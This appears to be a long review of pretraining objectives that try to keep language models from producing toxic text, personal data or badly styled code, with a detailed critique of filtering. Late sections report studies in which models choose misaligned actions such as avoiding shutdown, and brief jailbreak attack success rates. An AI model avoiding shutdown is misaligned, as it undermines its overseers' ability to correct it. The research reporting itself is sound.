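| LAMBADA accuracy | Just above MLE | Below MLE | Equal to MLE | Below MLE | Below MLE |
| **Code style (PEP8)** | | | | | |
| Misalignment score | Second | Best | Slight drop | Slight drop | Slight drop |
| KL rise | Smaller | Largest | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
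| HumanEval pass@100 | Below MLE | Equal to MLE | Lowest | Below MLE | Below MLE |

### Toxicity

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of unprompted text about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the order of conditional training and filtering could still be due to chance if their scores are close.

The worst samples improved as well. The researchers plotted the scores of 10,240 samples from each model, and high scores were rarest under conditional training. The measures of the worst samples fell about as much as the average did.

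Conditional training also had the smallest KL rise of the five objectives, so it beat the other four on both main measures. It and maximum likelihood were the only methods on the Pareto frontier for toxicity.

Under both conditional training and filtering, the misalignment score was still falling when training ended. Korbak and colleagues infer that more training data would lower it further. This is plausible, but they did not train for longer to check.

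Adversarial prompts changed the order. After ten rounds of the search, conditional training still had an average score up to ten times lower than maximum likelihood, but unlikelihood training was the most robust by a wide margin. The single worst prompts show how large the differences were:

| Objective | Average toxicity of responses to the worst prompt found |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.96 |
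| Conditional training | 0.16 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.008 |

The worst prompt the automated search found for the unlikelihood model was the single letter "B", and the model's responses to it were still less toxic on average than what the maximum-likelihood model wrote with no prompt. The researchers got a similar result with a fixed set of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. The unlikelihood model's robustness is therefore not just a result of the search failing to find worse prompts.

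However, the same unlikelihood model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test. The penalty was meant to affect only toxic sentences, so this result suggests that it also damaged the prediction of ordinary text. That damage may explain some of the model's robustness to adversarial prompts, because a model that often writes incoherent text will produce fewer coherent insults. The toxicity scores alone can't show how much of the robustness comes from this. Despite its robustness, the unlikelihood model would be a poor choice for a chatbot.

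On LAMBADA, conditional training scored slightly higher than maximum likelihood. Filtering, RWR and AWR scored lower than maximum likelihood, by a wider margin than in the personal-data task.

### Personal data

Conditional training again had the best misalignment score, 0.0013, or about one detected item per 770 characters. Most of these items are probably harmless names.

Filtering came second and had the largest KL rise. Conditional training beat it on both main measures, so filtering is not on the frontier for this task. Part of the KL rise may come from the measure's bias against models that avoid names. But the filtered model also did worse than maximum likelihood on LAMBADA, so it seems to have lost some ability.

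For personal data, conditional training is on the frontier but is not best on both measures. At least one other objective must have stayed closer to GPT-3 while producing more personal data.

Unlikelihood training reduced personal data only slightly. It was also the least robust objective against adversarial prompts, and the only one not significantly more robust than maximum likelihood. This is the reverse of its result on toxicity. The choice of sentences to penalise does not explain its failure, because conditional training produced the cleanest text with the same cut-off of zero. Under that cut-off, a sentence counted as bad if Scrubadub found any personal data in it. The unlikelihood model matched maximum likelihood on LAMBADA, so it lost little ability.

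The worst prompts for personal data also show that conditional training's "good" label can fail when the prompt itself is full of such data. Three prompts, each a list of five e-mail addresses, led to responses with average scores between 0.054 and 0.058. The worst prompt found for the maximum-likelihood model, "Twitter:", reached only 0.036. The researchers ran a separate search for each model, however, so the maximum-likelihood model might have done as badly with the lists of addresses, and the result does not prove that conditional training made the model more vulnerable. The average over all prompts hides this failure, and one effective prompt may be enough to harm privacy.

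### Code style

Filtering produced the cleanest code, followed by conditional training. Unlikelihood training, RWR and AWR brought only slight improvements. Filtering also had the largest KL rise, so choosing between it and conditional training means trading cleaner code against a smaller KL rise, and both methods are on the frontier. The caption of the paper's main chart calls conditional training strictly optimal for code, which would make it best on both measures, but this contradicts the text, which gives filtering the better misalignment score. Korbak repeats both statements in his thesis.

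The filtered model was the furthest from Codex as measured by KL, but on HumanEval it was the only one of the five to match maximum likelihood on pass@100. This may be because Codex often breaks PEP8's rules on spacing and line length. A model trained on tidier files would then assign Codex's programs a low probability but still be able to solve the problems. Pass@100 allows a hundred attempts at each problem, though, and on pass@10 the filtered model fell short of maximum likelihood like the others, so filtering would still be a disadvantage for someone who needs a correct program within a few attempts.

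Conditional training did less well on HumanEval than on the prose benchmarks, and filtering, RWR and AWR all matched or beat it. The test setup may be partly responsible. During training, almost every line of code had a label in front of it. For the style measurements, the researchers let the model write a "good" label before each new line and removed the labels afterwards. For HumanEval, they put one "good" label at the start and blocked all later labels, so the model had to write whole programs in a format it had rarely seen.

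Unlikelihood training scored lowest on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, at both pass@10 and pass@100, even though its penalty for code had only a hundredth of the weight used for prose. It also made the code only slightly tidier.

The adversarial results are less informative for code because errors in the prompt count towards the score. The worst prompt for the conditional model scored 0.71, compared with 0.41 for maximum likelihood. But that prompt was ten assignments written on one line without spaces, such as `A=1;B=2;`, so many of the errors were in the prompt.

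### Text classification after fine-tuning

The researchers tested both sets of prose models on GLUE, a collection of classification tasks. The table also shows how much of the benefit of pretraining each toxicity model kept, where 100% is the maximum-likelihood model's lead over an untrained network.

| Objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | Share of pretraining's benefit kept | GLUE average, personal-data models |
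|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 72.1 | 100% | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 96% | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 94% | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 82% | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 67% | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 26% | 70.1 |
| Untrained network | 53.4 | 0% | – |

The RWR toxicity model kept only about a quarter of the benefit. On STS-B, which tests rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, it scored 36.5, compared with 76.3 for maximum likelihood and 28.1 for the untrained network. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, it scored 56.4, slightly below the untrained network's 57.8. AWR did better overall but was also weak on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 16.8 against 33.8 for maximum likelihood.

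Unlikelihood training lost the most on a different task, SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Its toxicity model scored 81.9, the lowest of the six pretrained models and only two points above the untrained network. Harsh reviews share vocabulary with insults, so the penalty may have weakened what the model learned about such words. Consistent with this, the personal-data model trained with unlikelihood scored 89.9, about as high as maximum likelihood.

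Most of these losses disappear in the personal-data models. Unlikelihood training and AWR have the two highest GLUE averages, at 72.9 and 72.7, so neither shows a loss. Their lead is not good evidence that they improve a model, because repeated fine-tuning runs typically varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points. RWR's average is lower, at 70.1, but its runs varied by 2.3 points, so that gap may also be chance.

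AWR and unlikelihood training did not harm the model's abilities in every task. AWR lost six points on GLUE in one task and none in the other. Unlikelihood training had very low LAMBADA accuracy in the toxicity task but matched maximum likelihood in the personal-data task. The absence of a loss is only weak evidence in favour of either objective, because both hardly reduced the amount of personal data, and an objective that changes a model's behaviour very little can be expected to do little harm to its abilities.

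Training settings may explain part of the contrast for RWR and AWR. In the toxicity task, the researchers used a batch size of 1,024 for these two objectives, because of its effect on training loss, and 64 for the other four. The total number of tokens was the same, so the RWR and AWR models received a sixteenth as many parameter updates. In the GLUE results for toxicity, these models therefore differ from the others in training schedule as well as objective. In the personal-data task, all six objectives used a batch size of 64.

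### Variety and repetition

None of the objectives made the prose models collapse into constant repetition or a tiny vocabulary. Models trained with unlikelihood, RWR or AWR used about as wide a range of tokens overall as the maximum-likelihood model, but their individual texts were slightly more repetitive. Conditional training and, to a lesser degree, filtering reduced the overall range of tokens but kept repetition within each text closer to the maximum-likelihood level.

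A model that stops using insults or names can be expected to lose some variety. The slight increase in repetition is harder to justify, since neither task required it. These measures make it unlikely that conditional training and filtering achieved their clean scores by repeating the same few phrases.

### How far the ranking applies

Korbak and colleagues conclude that conditional training consistently outperforms the alternatives, except that unlikelihood training is more robust to adversarial prompts about toxicity and filtering does better on HumanEval. There are at least two more exceptions in their results. Filtering also had a better misalignment score than conditional training for code, and RWR and AWR matched or beat conditional training on HumanEval. Conditional training clearly leads for prose, but whether it leads for code depends on how much weight one gives to style, KL and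 working programs.

The ranking also comes from models that were very small even by 2023 standards. Larger models might separate insults from harmless uses of the same words more easily, which would help unlikelihood training. Filtering might also hurt larger models more, if they have the capacity to learn from the documents it removes. The 2023 experiment did not test either possibility, because every model was the same size.

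As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of all six objectives on larger language models. The closest later comparison is the billion-parameter OLMo experiment by Wang and colleagues, which also covered unlikelihood training and loss masking but not RWR, AWR or conditional training.

Wang and colleagues' results support part of the 2023 finding on unlikelihood training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On general text from the model's original training collection, all the methods had a perplexity of about 10.8, so the penalty did no visible damage there. On harmless Reddit posts, unlikelihood training had a perplexity of 17.9, against 17.2 for a model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences. The harm was therefore small and limited to text that resembled the penalised material. This is much milder than the damage in the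 2023 experiment, where LAMBADA accuracy was very low. Scale may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that Wang and colleagues started from a capable model and penalised under 1% of the tokens in the last stage of its training.

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), a robotics paper, is closer in design to the 2023 comparison. It trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and compares AWR-style weighting, filtering and quality labels on 24 tasks, using the same scores for all three methods. As in the 2023 experiment, the filtered models repeat the remaining data so that they train for as long as the others. But the comparison leaves out unlikelihood training, and the models imitate movements instead of text, so its ranking may not hold for language models.

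Other work has developed the best-performing approach without repeating the comparison. Korbak and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2, which obtained good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. *Introspective X Training* (2026) trains language models on text accompanied by feedback on its quality from another model, and aims to get more ability from the same amount of computation. Neither shows how the other objectives would perform at that scale. For RWR and AWR, the direct evidence from language-model pretraining still seems to consist of three small models each.

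## Filtering: how the cut-off is set and what is lost

Filtering ranked first or second for clean output on every task in the 2023 experiment, but the filtered models lost some ability. Judging by the published settings, this may be because the cut-offs were too strict. Most of the discarded text was probably harmless, and so little remained that the models were trained on it several times.

### The objective and the procedure

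For a document $x$ made of $|x|$ segments, the filtering objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R(x^i)$ is the reward of the $i$-th segment and $t$ is the cut-off. A document that passes contributes its ordinary log-likelihood. A document that fails contributes nothing, so the model never sees it, even as context.

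In practice, Korbak and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They averaged the segment rewards of each document.
2. They set the cut-off at a chosen percentile of these averages.
3. They discarded every document below it.
4. They trained by maximum likelihood on the remaining documents, going through them repeatedly until they had used the budget of 3.32 billion tokens.

The settings published with *cocky_carson*, the model released for the personal-data task, list plain maximum likelihood as the objective and a filter threshold for the data. Filtering also used the same learning rate and batch size as maximum likelihood in all three tasks, so any loss of ability comes from the choice of text or from chance. In the toxicity task, RWR and AWR differed from maximum likelihood in both objective and training schedule, so their results combine the two effects.

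Because the cut-off is a percentile, it keeps a fixed share of the documents however clean or dirty the collection is. In a very clean collection, it would discard the same share, and nearly all of the discarded documents would be harmless.

Rewards are never above zero, so the cut-off is a negative number. The published settings leave out the minus sign, as does the rest of this section, so a lower score is cleaner and a document passes if its average score is below the cut-off.

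### One toxic sentence in a hundred

The toxicity cut-off was 0.00078. Suppose a document has 99 sentences with a toxicity score of 0.0005 and one with a score of 0.9. Its average is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.0005 + 0.9}{100} \approx 0.0095$$

which is about twelve times the cut-off. Filtering therefore discards 99 clean sentences to get rid of one bad one.

A longer document dilutes the bad sentence, but with the same scores, a document would need more than 3,200 sentences to pass. The average document in the experiment had about 1,700 tokens, or perhaps 70 sentences, so a single plainly toxic sentence was enough to exclude almost any document at this cut-off.

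A document can also fail without containing a toxic sentence. If every sentence scores 0.0008, the average is just above the cut-off, even though each sentence has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, according to Detoxify. Such scores were common. In the discussion below their Alignment Forum post, Korbak and colleagues said that only about 5% of sentences were safe enough to be labelled "good" in conditional training, where the cut-off was 0.00056. The 99 clean sentences in the earlier example would be among that 5%, so most real documents had less room for a bad sentence than the document in that example.

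In this range, small biases in the scorer matter a lot. If Detoxify scores harmless sentences about some group at 0.0008 and other harmless sentences at 0.0005, a cut-off of 0.5 would keep documents made up of either kind, but a cut-off of 0.00078 would remove every document made up of sentences about that group and keep the others.

### How much text the filter kept

Korbak and colleagues said in a forum reply that they trained the filtered models on the best-scoring 25% of the data, for about four passes. They used a separate cut-off of 5% for the "good" labels in conditional training.

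The documentation for Korbak and colleagues' code does not quite fit this answer. They label the filtered models "Filtering median" in their list of released models. If this means that the cut-off was the median document score, filtering kept half the documents. The label might also refer to the middle of several cut-offs they tried. The direct answer is better evidence, but it is a short reply in a comment thread and does not give separate figures for the three tasks.

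The share kept determines both how much different text the model sees and how often it sees it:

| Share of tokens kept | Different tokens | Passes needed for 3.32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (maximum likelihood) | 3.32 billion | 1 |
| 50% | 1.66 billion | 2 |
| 25% | 0.83 billion | 4 |
| 5% | 0.17 billion | 20 |

A filter that keeps a quarter of the documents may keep less than a quarter of the tokens. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, and one toxic sentence excludes a document, then a document of 10 sentences passes 90% of the time, one of 100 sentences 37% of the time, and one of 500 sentences less than 1% of the time. Such a filter mostly keeps short documents, so the model would need more than four passes over the remaining data and would see little long text. It therefore helps to measure the share of tokens kept as well as the share of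 documents.

Most of what the filter removed was probably harmless. Mendu and colleagues classed at most about 4% of web pages as toxic. If the same rate held for the documents in this experiment and filtering removed 75% of them, at least 71 of every 75 discarded documents were not toxic.

Korbak and colleagues also trained models with different cut-offs, for both filtering and conditional training, and plotted how each cut-off affected the balance between clean output and capability. They gave no numbers for these runs and did not discuss the results in the text. They chose the final cut-offs by misalignment score and KL divergence from GPT-3, so a developer who cares more about benchmark scores might prefer a laxer cut-off.

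### What the cut-offs for personal data and code exclude

The personal-data cut-off was 0.000286 detected items per character, or about one per 3,500 characters. Scrubadub also counts names, so a document of 7,000 characters (about 70 sentences) could contain two names, but a third would exclude it, even if all three were mentions of the same city.

The code-style cut-off allows about one violation per 424 characters. The value is listed more precisely, as 0.002361 violations per character, in the settings of *curious-filtering*, a run that trained the filtered code model further.

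Both conversions assume that all segments are equally long. The filter averages the segment scores with equal weight, so a fault in a short segment counts for more relative to its length. The table shows how long a document must be to pass with a single fault if the rest is perfect.

| The only fault in the document | Score of that segment | Length needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| One e-mail address in a 100-character sentence | 0.01 | 35 sentences |
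| "The capital of France is Paris." | 0.065 | 226 sentences |
| An 82-character line of code that is too long | 0.012 | 6 lines |
| `def f():` after one blank line instead of two | 0.125 | 53 lines |
| `x,y=5,6` | 0.43 | 182 lines |

A Python file in which every sixth line is slightly too long can pass while a 150-line file with one cramped assignment fails, because the score divides the faults in each segment by the segment's length and then averages across segments. Dividing all the faults in a document by its total number of characters would avoid this problem.

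The researchers did not report which documents the filter removed, but the published settings suggest that the personal-data filter removed most news, biography, history and correspondence, and kept text that rarely names anyone, such as mathematics or technical instructions. The style filter would have had less effect on subject matter, because programs for any purpose can follow PEP8.

### Three possible causes of the capability loss

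Filtering could make a model less capable in three ways. The model trains on fewer different documents, it trains on each one several times, and whole subjects may be missing from the data.

The first cause would apply even if the filter chose its documents at random. With 0.83 billion different tokens instead of 3.32 billion, the training data contains fewer facts, rare words and ways of writing. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that more diverse training data improves a model's general knowledge and its performance on new tasks, and they give this as a reason for building their collection from 22 sources. A filter that removes most of the text from some of those sources reduces this diversity further.

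A model learns less from a second pass over a document than from a first pass over a new one, because it has already adjusted its parameters to the repeated text. Further passes increasingly teach it the exact wording, which is a risk when the text contains personal data. If Scrubadub misses a name in a document that passes the filter, the model trains on that name four times instead of once and is more likely to memorise it.

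The third cause is that filtering changes the mix of subjects in the remaining text. A model trained on little text about people and places will predict such text badly, however many documents it was given on other subjects.

Filtering lowered the GLUE average by only about a point in both prose tasks, and that loss came from all three causes together. Repetition alone therefore lowered the average by about a point at most, unless the cleaner text had a benefit that offset part of the damage. For code, the filtered model matched maximum likelihood on pass@100 despite the repetition, though repetition may have contributed to its lower pass@10.

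The individual GLUE tasks offer a little evidence that the filtered models missed some subject matter. On SST-2, which uses film reviews, the model trained on data filtered for toxicity scored 87.2, against 89.0 for maximum likelihood, and the model trained on data filtered for personal data scored 87.6, against 90.0. Reviews contain both harsh words and the names of actors and directors, so either filter could have removed many similar texts. On QQP, which tests whether a model recognises duplicate questions, both filtered models scored within 0.4 points of maximum likelihood. With eight tasks and only three fine-tuning runs for each, this pattern could be a coincidence.

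Filtering's rank on KL also depends on how badly the other objectives did in each task, so its better rank for toxicity than for the other two tasks does not show that the toxicity filter did less harm. For personal data, missing subject matter probably contributed to the KL rise, along with the intended avoidance of names.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that filtering web text more aggressively for quality can make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. It proposed that a quality score is only a stand-in for what makes text useful, so selecting too strongly on the score eventually makes the selected text less useful. The same could happen with toxicity. A lax cut-off separates insults from ordinary text, but a cut-off of 0.00078 separates ordinary text with very low Detoxify scores from ordinary text with slightly higher ones.

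Training another model by maximum likelihood on a random quarter of the documents, repeated four times, would have helped to separate these causes, but Korbak and colleagues did not report such a run. That model would have had the same amount of repetition as the filtered one but all the original subjects. Comparing it with the ordinary model would show how much performance is lost by having less text and repeating it, and comparing it with the filtered model would show how much is lost because of what the filter removed.

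### Avoiding repetition with a larger pool

Documents were repeated because the experiment gave every objective the same pool. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a developer with plenty of raw text could avoid the repetition by scoring four times as much, keeping the best quarter and training on each document once. The experiment took its prose from only about 1% of the Pile, so more was available.

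The drawback is the computation needed for scoring. In the toxicity experiment, where the scorer was as large as the model, scoring four times as much text would have taken more computation than training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same scorer would add only about 2.4% to the training computation. A larger pool would also not restore missing subjects, because the filter would discard the same kinds of document from it.

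Not every developer can replace the text that a filter removes. Korbak and colleagues point out that a shortage of high-quality text already limits language models. A developer who trains on nearly all the suitable text has to either repeat some of what remains after filtering or shorten the training run.

### Whole documents against single sentences

Filtering was the only one of the five alternatives that acted on whole documents. In the hundred-sentence example, the other four could still learn from the 99 clean sentences. Part of filtering's capability loss therefore comes from discarding whole documents, but the experiment cannot show how much because it did not include a filter for single sentences.

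Deleting single sentences can remove context that the remaining text depends on. If a filter removes an insult from a forum thread but leaves the angry reply, the model learns to produce unprovoked angry replies. Loss masking avoids this by keeping the insult as context without training the model to predict it. Later experiments have tested loss masking on single tokens.

Filtering whole documents also helps keep the model's output clean, because it removes some toxic sentences that the scorer misses. Suppose a scorer detects only half of all toxic sentences, and a document contains four of them. If its errors are independent, it has a 94% chance of detecting at least one, and at a strict cut-off one is enough to remove all four. With an objective that acts on single sentences, the scorer would detect two of the four on average, and the model would train on the other two as if they were harmless.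 The errors are probably not independent, since a scorer that misses one veiled insult will tend to miss others like it, so the advantage is likely smaller than this calculation suggests.

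## Filtering in larger models: what later experiments found

Filtering can be used to stop a style of output, such as insults; to withhold knowledge, such as how to make a weapon; or to shape dispositions, meaning what a model tends to choose. Korbak and colleagues mainly tested its effect on style. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, with models up to 55 times as large as theirs, filtering was effective at withholding knowledge. It changed dispositions less than adding good examples did, and removing toxic text sometimes made a model harder to detoxify later.

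The 2023 personal-data task falls between two of these aims, because a particular person's phone number is knowledge but the tendency to write phone numbers is a style. Scrubadub counts any number in the right format, real or invented, so the misalignment score mostly measured the tendency to write phone numbers.

### Toxic text and later detoxification

In their 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text from C4, plus forum posts that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text the same and trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

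The table compares the version without 4chan text to the one with 10%. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, out of 100, for continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, and loss is the average per token on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
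| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model about 50% more toxic. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the model trained on clean text. The gap was widest after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and narrow after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The loss of 3.23 under strong steering suggests that some of the very low toxicity in that row comes from damage to the text.

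Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, and a model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the direction is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with twelve features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them removed most of the difference. If toxicity shares a direction with harmless concepts, steering a model away from it disturbs those concepts too.

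The same mechanism could explain why a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it. Most insults consist of ordinary words, so the model needs examples to learn which uses are abusive. The OLMo models got steadily better at classifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity from the models' activations more accurately, by about one percentage point on average.

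The experiment does not show that developers should add 4chan posts to their data, because part of the benefit may come from the posts' informal style. C4 contains little forum conversation of any kind, and there was no comparison model trained on harmless forum posts. Steered models also became more toxic again once the share of toxic text passed 10%. But a share of 5%, not far above the natural rate on the web, lowered toxicity after direct preference optimisation from 29.7 to 19.9. This is evidence against trying to remove every toxic page from the pretraining data of a model that will be post-trained.

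The evidence on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is weaker. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the model with 10% 4chan text and 46% against the clean one. With so few requests, this gap could be due to chance.

### Withholding technical knowledge

Filtering worked much better when the aim was to keep knowledge of a technical subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing requests, but cannot as easily teach it knowledge it never learned.

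Their filter had two stages. A program kept every document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list and passed the rest to a classifier. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models were trained on a small part of their text more than once to match the training length of the unfiltered model.

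When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the post-training methods.

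However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer removed. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models much worse at using such passages. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied a passage.

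### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

A classifier needs the words on both sides of a token to decide whether it is medical, since "virus", for example, may refer to a disease or to a computer program. The researchers trained two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one from right to left, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined activations. They then tested two ways of using its labels. Loss masking excludes medical tokens from the training loss, but the model being trained can still learn something about them by reading them as context. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

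The team compared token filtering with document filtering in 521-million-parameter models, varying the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. When both methods worsened prediction of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened prediction of biology text less.

The effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed only about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained on filtered documents, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the model trained with token removal. The second figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model in the series. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training computation grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model used roughly 1/870 as much as the largest. Larger filtered models still got better at predicting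 medical text, but much more slowly than unfiltered ones.

Other tests also showed a loss of medical knowledge. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On free-form health questions, the correctness scores of the models with token filtering were about a tenth of the unfiltered model's. Some of their answers were fluent but false, and others repeated the same word over and over.

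Retraining a filtered model to match the unfiltered one took more medical text than retraining a model treated with RMU, a method meant to erase knowledge after pretraining.

| Method | Retraining text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

These results depend on a good classifier. The best one disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few random errors made filtering much less effective. A lower cut-off removes more tokens and makes the model somewhat worse at everything, but it can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn the remaining subjects from less text.

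### Why ignorance works for facts and not for insults

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success in filtering out technical knowledge did not match other results on toxic and harmful text. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because technical facts are precise and appear in only a small part of the training text, while a tendency such as toxicity does not require precise knowledge. For example, a model can form an insult from "brain", "smaller" and "pea", words it learned from harmless pages, but it cannot work out the steps of an unfamiliar laboratory procedure from common words.

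A refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford supports this explanation. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. It may have learned to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. That rule would not work for toxicity, because the words in an insult are familiar and only their combination is abusive.

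In the same experiment, the model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so withholding a subject can also make a model harder to control. Even models trained on token-filtered data lost some ability to distinguish topics within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

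### Filtering to shape dispositions

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI systems influences how a model behaves when it acts as one. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the first on unfiltered text. For the second, they removed 9.3% of the pretraining text using a list of terms that covered AI in general and hostile non-human characters in fiction. They trained the other two on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

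They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The added documents covered some of these scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
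| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly affected the base model, but much less than adding good examples did. Combining the two worked about as well as adding the examples alone. After post-training, and when instructed to behave well, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

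The researchers suggest that the filtered model did worse because its training data contained almost no examples of an AI system facing such a decision. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so the model learns from them what to do as well as what to avoid. The filter removed both good and bad descriptions of AI, so the experiment is a weak test of removing only the bad ones.

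Choosing at random would give 50% misaligned choices, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as a bad disposition. Choosing between two written options is also easier than behaving well throughout a long task. Each model was trained only once, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%.

A later experiment found less benefit from filtering. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the training loss all documents that a classifier rated as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. Other models also trained on short first-person comments that judged documents by a list of 35 principles.

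In a set of moral dilemmas, the filtered model ranked learning and creativity highest, as the unfiltered one did. Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first and chose risky actions less often. The filtering result is consistent with *Alignment Pretraining*, because harmful web pages contain little about how an AI system should behave.

The comments also seemed to work better when the model learned from the harmful documents. In a smaller version of the experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the comments but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents. Its score on a test of the principles then fell to about that of an ordinary model. This is only one comparison, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but like the results on toxicity, it suggests that a model may need to learn from bad examples to respond to them well.

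Adding examples is not always better than removing text, however. Good examples can teach a model how to act, but adding false statements does not remove true ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by adding documents with false biological information, and found no convincing improvement. In some cases, fine-tuning on those documents raised scores on the filtered subject, perhaps because the model picked up clues that helped it guess.

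### General ability when filters remove less text

The filters that reduced ability in the 2023 experiment were far stricter than the later ones.

| Experiment | Largest model | Text removed | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, toxicity | 124 million | About 75% of documents | GLUE average fell from 72.1 to 71.0 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 8% to 9% of documents | No apparent loss outside biology |
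| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | 9.3% of pretraining text | Average on seven tests fell from 0.49 to 0.48 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Tokens or documents about medicine | No noticeable loss outside biology |

The rows show that a filter that removes less than a tenth of the text can leave standard benchmark scores almost unchanged. Because the tests differ, the rows do not show exactly how much performance is lost for each percentage of text removed. A model may also lose abilities that standard benchmarks do not cover. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, the score on a test of spelling and characters fell from 0.33 to 0.28, though with one run per model this could be chance.

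The amount of available text matters too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that not filtering text for quality can be the best choice when computation is plentiful and text is limited. It cites earlier work that found diminishing returns from repeating text after around four passes, roughly the number that the filtered models of 2023 made through their text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the filtered model had 453.5 billion different tokens for a budget of 500 billion, so repeats made up less than a tenth of its training text.

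### What developers report about their filters

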